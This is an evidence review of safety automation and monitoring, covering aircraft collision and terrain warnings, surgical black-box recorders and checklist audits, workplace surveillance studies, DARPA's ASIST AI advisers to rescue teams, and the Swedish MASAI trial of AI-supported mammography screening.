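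Pilots have also disobeyed TCAS fairly often. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 on radar recordings of airliners around Boston. When TCAS instructed pilots to climb, only about one response in eight was as quick and strong as its designers had assumed. In about a quarter of cases, the pilots moved in the opposite direction. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. That judgement may often have been right, but the Washington accident shows how easily a pilot can look at the wrong aircraft.

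Some of this disobedience occurs because TCAS doesn't account for the smaller distances that visual separation allows. ACAS Xa may help. According to FAA studies cited by the NTSB, it gives 65% fewer alerts than TCAS and improves safety by 20%. Those results come from simulations based on real encounters, and no airline was using the system when the NTSB published its report.

### From warning about the ground to avoiding it

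Ground-proximity warning systems warn pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into terrain. The first ones measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if, for example, it was sinking too fast. The United States began requiring them on airliners in 1974. Wiener and Curry reported a "dramatic reduction" in such crashes by 1980, though they gave no counts and other safety measures may have contributed. Pilots complained about frequent false alarms, but Wiener and Curry judged the system clearly worthwhile.

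Pilots could ignore ground-proximity warnings. In 1978 a captain approaching Rochester, New York, continued despite three of them and crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast. The aircraft ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person.

Early systems also gave little notice of steep mountains, because they sensed only the ground directly below. Near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, an American Airlines crew got about 12 seconds' warning and started to climb at once, but left the speed brakes out and hit a ridge. The crash killed 159 people. Later systems compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so they can warn earlier. In 2012, a Sukhoi airliner with such a system hit Mount Salak in Indonesia on a demonstration flight, despite a warning that began 38 seconds before impact. The captain had assumed that the terrain map was wrong and switched the warnings off. All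 45 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found in simulations that the crew could have waited up to 24 seconds after the first warning and still cleared the mountain.

Fighter pilots may be unable to respond to a warning because hard turns can make them lose consciousness. In 2014 the US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16s. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a terrain map. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

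Engineers designed the system to take control only at almost the last moment. A pilot who is flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up by then, so the system seldom interferes with a deliberate manoeuvre. This avoids much of the problem of needless interventions, which would be worse than needless warnings because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept taking the controls. Pilots can override it, which puts them on the loop, at least while they are conscious.

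In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep, supersonic dive. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him to recover, but he could not hear. The automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots, and later counts have passed ten of each. These are the Air Force's own figures, and some of the pilots might have avoided a crash without the system, but there is little doubt that it saved those who were unconscious.

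Avoiding the ground is easier to automate than avoiding another aircraft, because the ground does not move and the right manoeuvre is nearly always to climb. Two aircraft need compatible manoeuvres, which TCAS can already coordinate. Airbus has introduced an autopilot mode that flies a resolution advisory automatically unless the pilots take over. This mode would have made the Tupolev climb unless the crew overrode it to follow the controller. It would not have helped the jet in Washington, because TCAS gave no resolution advisory for it to fly.

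## Recording surgical teams

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, investigators could correct the crew's memories because the ship had recorded its own data. Surgical teams rarely have such recordings. *Computer vision in surgery* points out that other people usually learn what happened in an operation from a note the surgeon dictates afterwards, or guess it from how the patient fares. Some hospitals have therefore installed recorders, commonly called black boxes after those on aircraft. Unlike TCAS, most of them only record the team during the work, and people study the recordings later.

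The best-known surgical recorder is the OR (operating room) Black Box, invented by the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov. Nearly 40 institutions in North America and Europe were using it by 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nearly 40 hospitals use AI black boxes for surgeries*. The article cites an estimate that a recorder costs $100,000 to install and the analysis costs $25,000 a year.

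### From video to counts

Wall cameras film the whole room and microphones record the talk. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the system also records the picture from the camera inside the patient. It synchronizes these recordings with the patient's vital signs and equipment data. For *Assessment of 3-Dimensional vs 2-Dimensional Imaging and Technical Performance*, Gabrielli, Saun and colleagues (2020) recorded 50 weight-loss operations this way. Each recording started once the patient had a breathing tube in and stopped just before the team took it out.

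Trained analysts then go through the recording with a standard form and mark errors, events and distractions. A technical error is a failure to complete an action as planned, or the use of a wrong plan, whether or not it causes harm. An event is an occurrence, such as bleeding, that may injure the patient. Gabrielli's analysts had no connection with the surgical team, and the researchers periodically checked that different analysts gave similar ratings.

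Software is taking over some of this coding. *Artificial intelligence in the operating room*, a 2025 review, found that programs identify the stage of an operation, the instruments and the anatomy with high accuracy, though mostly on small datasets that may not represent other hospitals. In *AI-powered monitoring of out-of-body idle time in laparoscopic general surgery* (2026), Dayan, Nizri and colleagues used AI to measure how long surgeons kept the camera outside the patient, usually to restore a clear picture.

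Reported accuracy can depend on which videos the researchers leave out. In *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* (2025), a program correctly detected when staff covered the patient with sterile drapes in 95 of 96 videos. But the researchers had excluded 11 other videos because the drapes were transparent or something blocked the view. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 99% to 89%. Drapes are also much easier to recognise than a remark that distracts the surgeon.

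Each hospital decides who sees the results and how long to keep them. Users of the OR Black Box have commonly blurred faces, altered voices and deleted the raw recordings after about 30 days, while keeping the counts. A hospital may also have to respond to patients who ask for their own recordings, as the Ottawa Hospital in Canada expected when it installed the system.

### What the recordings reveal

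*First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) covers 132 consecutive laparoscopic operations recorded at one academic hospital. The medians per operation were 20 errors, 8 events and 138 auditory distractions, such as alarms and opening doors. *Black Box Technology Shines Light on Improving OR Safety, Efficiency* (Peregrin, 2023) gives the total as 3,435 errors, or a mean of 26 per operation, so some operations had far more than the median.

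These numbers sound worse than they are. An error can be a clumsy grasp that the surgeon corrects at once, and the count of distractions depends heavily on the definition. *A Concern for Intraoperative Distractions and Interference* (Keogh and Laski, 2021) recorded about 19 distractions per operation in 46 operations at an Irish hospital. The other hospital is unlikely to have been seven times as distracting. Surgeons also seem to ignore most of the noise. In *Factors associated with surgeon's perception of distraction in the operating room* (Jung, Elfassy and Grantcharov, 2020), surgeons reported feeling distracted in 45% of 265 operations, and irrelevant conversation made this more likely.

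*Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of surgical recorders. It found an average of about one distraction a minute, but the studies differed so much that the average means little. All 17 used the OR Black Box, and Grantcharov co-authored 13. Most of the studies only described what the recorder had captured, but this included events that charts miss, such as near misses with a needle that surgeons insert blindly into the abdomen.

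Recordings can also reveal problems that are nobody's fault. *What Really Makes Surgery Safer* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how the researcher Patricia Trbovich uses them to study what goes right and how the room's layout and the position of equipment affect the outcome.

Recorders have been especially useful for detecting false paperwork. Teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist are meant to stop and talk before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) studied a Copenhagen department where a nurse ticks off 28 items on a computer, and compared those ticks with video of 45 operations from 2021. Teams had completed 89% of the items according to the medical records, but only 47% according to the video. The records also showed the final stage taking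 place in 93% of operations, when it took place in 80%.

The reviewers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse who silently checked for allergies got no credit, so 47% probably understates how much the teams checked. But the checklist is meant to ensure that everyone hears the answers, and silent checks don't do that. The staff had also agreed in writing to be recorded, so they knew a camera was on when they left out these items. Bainbridge had warned that operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and ticking boxes seems to have the same weakness.

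### Does recording improve anything?

Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *The Operating Room Black Box*, followed 3,879 operations at a hospital in Dallas. After the hospital changed its policy, more teams held the final debriefing, and compliance reached 85%. The recorder measured this improvement, but the policy change may well have caused it, and the study had no comparison group.

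At the same hospital, *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) found that better checklist scores were associated with lower mortality among 4,581 patients. Very sick patients may get hurried checklists and also be more likely to die, which would produce the same pattern. Even if good checklists did save lives, the study could not show that recording had improved the checklists.

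A randomised trial at Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York gives much stronger evidence of a change in behaviour. The hospital's own audits, with an observer in the room, had shown almost perfect use of the checklist. In 2013 an outside company began watching 23 operating rooms by video and applied a stricter test. Teams had to read from the card, pay attention, take enough time and do things in the right order. They passed the first stage in 25% of operations.

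The hospital then retrained everyone and chose some of the rooms at random to receive feedback. Auditors checked the video every two minutes and sent results to display boards and phones within three minutes. If a team failed part of the checklist, a manager's group told the team immediately so that it could repeat that part. The pass rate for the first stage rose to 64% in rooms with feedback and 40% in rooms without. Once every room had feedback, it reached 91%.

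All the rooms had cameras, so the gap between 64% and 40% is evidence that feedback helps, but it doesn't show whether recording alone does. RAND had no such comparison for its air-defence crews. The smaller improvement in the other rooms could have come from the retraining, or from staff who moved between rooms and brought new habits.

The company that sold the service paid for the trial. The auditors had no sound, so they could see a team pause over the card but could not tell whether it had discussed each item. Operations on the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body were too rare for the trial to show whether feedback prevented them.

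### Help during the operation

People watching video gave the prompts in New York, and people still give much of the live help. 太原新闻网's *远程手术室装上“黑匣子”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a recorder called MIRACQ that let heart surgeons in Beijing follow a valve replacement 2,000 kilometres away. Over the audio link, a senior surgeon advised the operating surgeon to stitch up a small pouch of the heart before fitting the new valve, because the pouch would be hard to reach afterwards.

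Software could give some prompts itself. *A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration using speech recognition* (2026) combines speech recognition with a check on who is speaking, which might catch an item that nobody has said aloud. Noise and overlapping voices make this difficult. Speech recognition errors would also interrupt teams that had done nothing wrong, and they might learn to ignore the prompts, as controllers did with conflict alerts. Researchers have tested live AI advice on human rescue teams, but it is not yet known whether automated prompts make surgery safer.

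### What being watched does to people

Psychologists have studied monitoring in many other jobs under the name *electronic performance monitoring*, which means using technology to observe, record and analyse how people work. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, although workers had better attitudes when it was more transparent and less invasive.

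A preliminary version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), used 73 samples and broke the results down by the reason workers were given for the monitoring. The table shows correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Zero means no relationship, and a positive number means monitored people scored higher.

| Stated purpose of monitoring | Performance | Stress |
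|---|---|---|
| All purposes together | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Appraisal, preventing losses or profit | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Safety or administration | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.30) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| No reason given | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |

A correlation of 0.19 is modest. If the two groups are equal in size and their stress scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen monitored worker will be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect.

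Monitoring for safety looks the most promising for improving performance, but its results varied widely between samples. None of the studies of monitoring for training and development measured stress. This gap matters for surgery because hospitals usually promise staff that recordings are for learning.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) separately analyzed 70 combined samples and likewise found slightly more stress and no overall relationship with performance. Some monitoring may still help. *The Invisible Eye?*, a 2014 field study, found better call quality where employees' performance was assessed more often. This fits the New York trial, in which staff who received prompt feedback did better than staff who were only monitored by camera.

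This evidence may not apply to operating rooms, where colleagues already watch each other work and outcomes depend on a team. *Ethics in the operating room*, a 2024 review, found that some authors expect recording to improve behaviour, while others expect it to add stress and worsen surgeons' performance. The concern about stress deserves attention because one small study in Siegel and Rotärmel's review linked a surgeon's moments of stress to poorer technique.

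Staff may also believe that the recording has a different purpose from the one they are told. The New York cameras monitored patient safety, but they also timed the gap between operations. For scheduled cases, the gap averaged 41 minutes in rooms with feedback and 48 minutes in rooms without. A nurse could reasonably suspect that management cared most about speed.

### Candour, discipline and the courts

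*Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* (Boet, Etherington and colleagues, 2021) describes the installation in Ottawa. The 15 patients and 9 administrators interviewed were mostly in favour. The 17 clinicians ranged from enthusiastic to threatened, and worried most about privacy and legal consequences. In *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room*, a survey of 679 people, 64% preferred video without sound, 21% wanted both and 12% wanted no recording.

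Recording operations without sound protects candour but loses important information. Reviewers cannot tell from silent video whether a team discussed the checklist or whether a nurse's warning went unanswered. The decisive mistakes on the USS Vincennes were spoken, so silent video would not have captured them.

The argument for keeping recordings secret is that people who fear a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing will speak less openly or refuse to be recorded, and the hospital will learn nothing. Supporters of disclosure argue that a patient under anaesthesia cannot be a witness, so the recording may be the only impartial account of an injury. Both arguments are reasonable, but the evidence for secrecy is mostly what clinicians say they fear, and little research has measured whether they actually say less.

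De-identification is the usual compromise. The New York hospital blurred the video, sent the auditors no sound and scored only teams, which helped it win over union and non-union staff. But it could not use the scores to find a surgeon who needed coaching. In a small department, the date and type of operation may still identify the surgeon. Researchers who want to link recordings to patients' outcomes need to know which patient each recording shows. Siegel and Rotärmel's review suggests an "honest broker", a third party who holds the identities and gives researchers only anonymous data.

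Surgical recordings have only patchy legal protection from disclosure. In the United States, a 2005 federal law shields material that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical record, and lawyers can dispute which category a raw video belongs to. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the federal law did not stop patients from obtaining incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. Deleting a recording early keeps it out of court only if no one yet has a duty to preserve it, and also destroys recordings that might have cleared the surgeon.

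Aviation offers a partial model for recording surgical teams. American rules restrict the release of cockpit voice recordings, and the FAA does not use them to penalise airline pilots. But investigators normally listen to those recordings only after something has gone wrong. Recording routine operations is closer to the programmes in which airlines analyse data from ordinary flights with the crews' names removed.

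A hospital can also promise to use recordings only for learning. Administrators in Ottawa wanted this, but some clinicians did not trust the hospital's management, and such a promise does not bind a court. The programme therefore let patients and staff opt out at four points, the last up to 48 hours after surgery. This gives people control but also lets them withdraw the recording of an operation that went badly, which may be the one most worth studying.

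## AI advisers to human rescue teams

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year research programme funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested whether software could improve a team's work while it was in progress. Most surgical recorders, by contrast, can help a team only after the operation. The ASIST software monitored three people during a simulated rescue and sent them written advice. According to DARPA's *ASIST*, a summary of the programme, the aim was to give machines a "theory of mind", the human skill of inferring what other people know and want. The software could not rescue anyone itself, so the experiments tested machine monitoring of human teams rather than AI as a full team member.

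### Three players who need each other

*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's main experiment on advice. Teams of three strangers searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. They connected from their own computers, talked over a voice call and played two 17-minute missions.

| Role | Special ability | What only this player could find out |
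|---|---|---|
| Medic | Stabilises victims | Which type of injury a victim has |
| Engineer | Clears rubble | Which rooms are likely to collapse |
| Transporter | Moves fastest | Whether a room contains a victim, without going in |

Anyone could carry a victim, but the team scored only if the medic had stabilised the victim and somebody took them to the evacuation point for their injury. The medic could stabilise the most serious cases only with a teammate nearby. Players could also place markers, such as "threat room", which appeared on a shared map. If the engineer didn't report unsafe rooms, the team would lose time freeing trapped players.

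### Estimating what each player knows

The advisers received a record of every action and marker, each player's field of view, and the players' survey answers. They did not receive the locations of undiscovered victims or unsafe rooms. An adviser could work out that a player had never seen a certain marker, but it couldn't simply direct the team to the next victim.

Six research groups each built an adviser, using different methods. Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, had already tested the groups' programs on 64 teams without letting them give advice. The researchers secretly gave one player in each team a different key to the markers, so that a marker meaning "no victim here" to two players meant "regular victim here" to the third. The programs had to infer who had which key and predict whether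 the third player would enter a room that a teammate had marked. They usually did better than guessing, but human observers beat all six on every test. The observers' lead was larger on the tests of false beliefs than on predicting the team's score. They had video and sound, while the programs relied mainly on game data, which may partly explain the gap.

One component estimated what players were about to forget. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, treated each victim whom a player had found but not yet evacuated as a memory with a strength *A*. The strength rises when the player treats, moves or marks the victim, and fades with time. The probability of forgetting the victim is

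P = 1 / (1 + e^((A − τ)/t))

where τ is the strength at which forgetting and remembering are equally likely, and *t* sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. The player's memory load is the sum of the odds of forgetting, P/(1 − P), over all these victims. A victim with a 50% chance of being forgotten adds 1 to the load, one with an 80% chance adds 4, and one with a 20% chance adds only 0.25.

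Without an adviser, teams with higher loads left more victims behind. This link largely disappeared in teams with AI advisers, and Lebiere and colleagues attribute this to advisers that used the estimate to time their reminders. Their explanation is plausible, but a weaker link between load and errors does not by itself mean that teams made fewer errors.

### Choosing when to interrupt

The adviser from the University of Southern California (USC) had no model of the building. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) explains that it used measurements from other programs, such as players' anxiety scores and the number of requests that teammates had ignored, to update its estimates of qualities such as coordination and motivation. It then calculated which message, if any, would raise them most. Each type of message had a trigger and could go out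 only once per mission. The builders set the strengths of the links in the adviser's model with what they called "significant guesswork".

The adviser could report that a player had ignored at least two requests from a teammate. After these reports, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, a result at least this good would occur about 12% of the time. Some improvement was also likely without any message, because the adviser stepped in when requests had piled up. A vaguer message suggested that someone help a player with many unanswered requests, and improvement followed in only 2 of 20 missions. People may ignore a request addressed to nobody in particular, though Pynadath and colleagues suspect that the suggestion was irrelevant to what the teams were trying to do.

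### Did advised teams rescue more people?

The experiment had 113 teams: 15 with no adviser, 14 with a human adviser and 14 with each of the six AI advisers. The human adviser produced no significant improvement over having no adviser, according to Pynadath and colleagues. This is weak evidence that human advice was useless, because an experiment with groups this small can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. The USC adviser's teams had the worst mission scores, but they had also scored lower on tests of game skill beforehand, and their adviser sent the fewest messages.

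Bendell and colleagues pooled results for the six AI advisers and classified teams' potential using tests of navigation, gaming and social skills. They found that AI advice strongly improved the performance of teams with low potential. This is plausible because weak teams make more mistakes that an adviser can point out. But the comparison groups were small and can have included only a few weak teams, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

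### Facts and encouragement

In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the AI advisers' messages by content and compared the mix each team received with that team's score in the second mission. Their companion paper, *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (2023), did the same for messages about what a player seemed to need or intend.

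| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation of a team's share with its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for a player | Five stabilised victims are waiting for transport | 3% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." | 30% | −0.24 |
| What a player seems to need or intend | You seem to need help with a critical victim | 14% | −0.08 (not significant) |

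The most common kind of message was therefore associated with lower scores, and one of the rarest with higher scores. In one 15-minute mission, an adviser sent the encouragement in the table 38 times and praised the team for adapting its behaviour another 11 times. These messages interrupted the players every 18 seconds on average and contained nothing they could use.

These are only correlations, and the shares depend on one another, because a team that gets more encouragement gets proportionally fewer facts. The advisers also behaved differently and advised different teams. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) partly accounts for this by comparing teams that had the same adviser. Among teams advised by Charles River Analytics' software, a larger share of facts correlated with higher scores (0.54)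 and a larger share of encouragement with lower scores (−0.56). Each comparison covered about 14 teams, and the researchers made many comparisons with a loose significance threshold, so some of their findings are probably false positives.

An adviser can also give advice because a team is doing badly. Teams that got a larger share of the USC adviser's reminders about markers placed fewer markers, as one would expect if the adviser reminded teams that were neglecting to place them. Messages about what a player seemed to need may likewise have gone to players who were already in trouble.

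I think the advantage of facts over encouragement is probably real, because each player knew only part of the situation. A fact could change what a player did next if that player didn't already know it and could still act on it. The advisers weren't especially good at this. Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that helped run the programme, told ASU News (*Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, 2024) that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had been "a bit limited".

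### TRIBE's second look

*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, August 2026) reanalysed what the players had said to one another. The method finds groups of words that tend to occur together and sorts missions into eight clusters by how much the team used each group. The clusters' average scores ranged from 421 to 635 points, and cluster membership accounted for about 18.5% of the variation in scores. The researchers then divided each mission into ten parts and checked whether a team moved to a higher-scoring or lower-scoring cluster after a message.

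After the USC adviser's messages, teams moved up 32.5% of the time and down 20.0% of the time. This net gain of 12.5 percentage points was the largest for any adviser, although the USC adviser's teams had the worst mission scores. The human adviser's net gain was 5.5 points, and the other five AI advisers had net losses of 0.4 to 1.9 points.

The two results are compatible because TRIBE measures how teams move between ways of talking, not how many rescues they make. Weak teams that start in low clusters have more room to move up. Teams also change how they talk as a mission goes on, and most left their first cluster when the planning period ended, no matter who was advising them.

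The 12.5 points also amount to a difference of only 10 moves. The USC adviser sent 80 messages, so the percentages correspond to 26 moves up and 16 moves down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The human adviser's figure comes from only 14 teams, too few to conclude that the software was the better adviser. Two of TRIBE's authors, Nikolos Gurney and David Pynadath, had also helped build the USC adviser.

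Jalal-Kamali and colleagues found that teams with no adviser spent more missions in the best clusters, and concluded that this group had been given stronger teams by chance. The clusters can't establish this because they are based on conversations during the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages, so a low cluster could reflect a weak team or bad advice. The USC teams' low scores on the earlier skill tests are better evidence of an uneven start.

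TRIBE may be more useful for deciding which teams need help. From the first tenth of a transcript, it predicted the mission's final cluster 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common cluster. Its accuracy reached 90% at the halfway point, but by then its input included half of the text being classified.

### A randomised trial of a coach

Seo and colleagues tested their coaching program, Socratic, in a randomised trial with 30 people in each group. Each participant's teammate was a computer-controlled robot, so the trial tested advice to individuals rather than to human teams. The pair had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck in one game and rescue seven flood victims in the other. The teammates could not communicate and usually could not see each other.

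Forty other people had first played the games while reporting where they meant to go. Socratic learned from these records to estimate a player's intention from their movements. It interrupts when

expected score with the best shared plan − expected score with the current plans > cost of interrupting + safety margin

In the box game, each step saved was worth one point. The researchers set the cost at 1 and the margin at 5, so the program intervened only if it estimated that a better plan would save more than six steps. It then paused the game and recommended a move, which the player could refuse.

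| Game | Average score with coaching | Average score without | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 90.8 | 78.6 | 0.74 |
| Flood | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.50 |

These are fairly large effects for about four interruptions per round in the box game and two in the flood game. The evidence is a little weaker than the published p-values imply, which were below 0.001 for the box game and below 0.01 for the flood game. With 30 results per group, an ordinary t-test on the published averages and spreads gives about 0.006 for the box game and 0.06 for the flood game. The published p-values fit 90 results per group, so the analysis probably treated each person's three rounds as results from different people.

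Socratic also had two advantages that a real adviser would often lack. It could see the whole game while each player saw only part of it, so a radio between the teammates might have produced some of the same benefit. The game also stopped for each message, so players missed nothing while reading.

### From volunteers to professional crews

ASIST's players were mostly young Minecraft users, with an average age of about 23, and the researchers recruited some through gaming competitions. A professional crew has trained together and has procedures for passing on information. If advice mainly helps weak teams, such a crew should gain less from it in routine work. But experienced crews still fail to share facts under pressure. On the Vincennes, the most useful message would have been a plain statement that the main computers had no military code for the approaching aircraft.

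Mistakes were also very common in the game. In missions where the USC adviser reported ignored requests, players failed to respond 46 times on average, so even a crude adviser had real mistakes to report. A trained crew might make a serious mistake once in hundreds of shifts. If an adviser to that crew had the same error rate as the USC adviser, most of its reports would be wrong, and the crew would learn to ignore it, as air traffic controllers did with many of their conflict alerts.

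The software would also have worse information. Minecraft supplied a perfect record of where everyone was and what was in view, while sensors in a smoke-filled building would miss much of this. If an adviser wrongly infers that a firefighter has seen a hazard, it will not warn them. But ASIST's advisers predate current language models, which could follow a crew's conversation and write less repetitive messages.

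A fire service that tried such an adviser could not rely on its crews' opinions to tell whether it worked. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) describes a later ASIST experiment on bomb disposal, in which a team's performance had no significant effect on its opinion of its AI adviser. The service would have to compare results with and without advice, preferably in a simulator, where it could stage rare emergencies often enough to count mistakes. It would also have to measure how much stress monitoring causes its crews, since volunteers in a game, unlike them, have no careers at risk.

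## Breast screening by two radiologists or by a radiologist and AI

Breast screening provides much better evidence than ASIST's small samples of teams, because screening programmes examine large numbers of women and later learn of many of the cancers radiologists missed. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women compared pairs of radiologists with a human-machine decision system in which software determined whether one or two radiologists examined each woman's images.

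### Why two radiologists

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In *double reading*, two radiologists examine the same mammogram and decide whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. The screening programme has a procedure for settling disagreements, such as a meeting or a third reader.

European guidelines recommend double reading because one radiologist misses cancers that another sees. The work is also monotonous. At a typical Swedish rate of 5 detected cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour sees a cancer about once every four hours. Bainbridge warned that attention to such uneventful displays fades much sooner than that.

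Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At the Swedish detection rate, the second radiologist adds roughly one in eleven of the cancers a pair finds. That is a modest gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

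Pairs of readers still miss cancers. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening. In retrospective studies, about 20–30% of them had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram that both readers missed. Most of the others probably showed little that a reader could have seen.

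In Germany the two radiologists read separately, but in the region around Malmö, where the Swedish trial took place, the second can see what the first decided. This probably makes them more likely to miss the same cancers. The trial compared AI with this kind of double reading, and independent double reading might have been harder to match.

### How the Swedish trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. It worked like this:

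1. A computer assigned each woman at random to ordinary double reading or to the AI workflow.
2. In the AI workflow, a program called Transpara gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
3. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those that scored 10 went to two.
4. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but read the images before switching on the program's marks around suspicious areas. Only examinations that scored 8 or more could have marks.
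5. Radiologists decided whom to recall, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. Their instructions were to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false.

A radiologist was therefore involved in every recall and clearance. But the program determined who got a second radiologist, and its score influenced the first.

Sixteen radiologists took part, and before each session they rolled a die to choose which group's images to read. This makes it unlikely that the AI group had better readers. However, the radiologists knew which group they were reading, so some may have tried harder in one than in the other.

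### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the amount of reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result, the interval cancers. The analysis covered 105,915 women.

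| | AI workflow | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI workflow found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings and no noticeable increase in false alarms. *Sensitivity* here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall.

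The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 78% because radiologists found more cancers at screening.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. So most of the additional cancers detected were probably either ones that would have been found later or ones that would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second leads to needless treatment. The details are fairly encouraging. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning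 they had not spread into surrounding tissue, but the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds will give a better answer, because if the AI workflow mainly found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in that group next time.

### No worse, but not proved better

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Lång's team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, the largest increase they considered acceptable in view of the work saved. At the control group's rate, that would have meant about 35 more per 100,000 women.

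The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The workflow narrowly passed because the top of that interval is below 1.20. The whole interval would have had to be below 1 to prove that the workflow was better. The results are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

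Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented a 12% reduction as something the trial had achieved, but if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The reduction in workload is much more certain, and may justify adopting the workflow in a programme that cannot hire enough radiologists.

In the same article, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, says the trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The software has also changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the trial's version with a newer one on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists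 had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening.

### What the remaining radiologist adds

MASAI compared a whole AI-supported workflow with reading by pairs of radiologists. The workflow changed which scans got a second reader, what the radiologist knew beforehand, where the AI's marks directed attention, and when to recall. The trial had no group in which one radiologist read without AI or in which AI worked alone, so its results can't show how much of the effect came from the software and how much from the radiologist. Gommers said in remarks quoted by AJMC that the study did not support replacing radiologists with AI. That is correct, because the trial did not test such a replacement.

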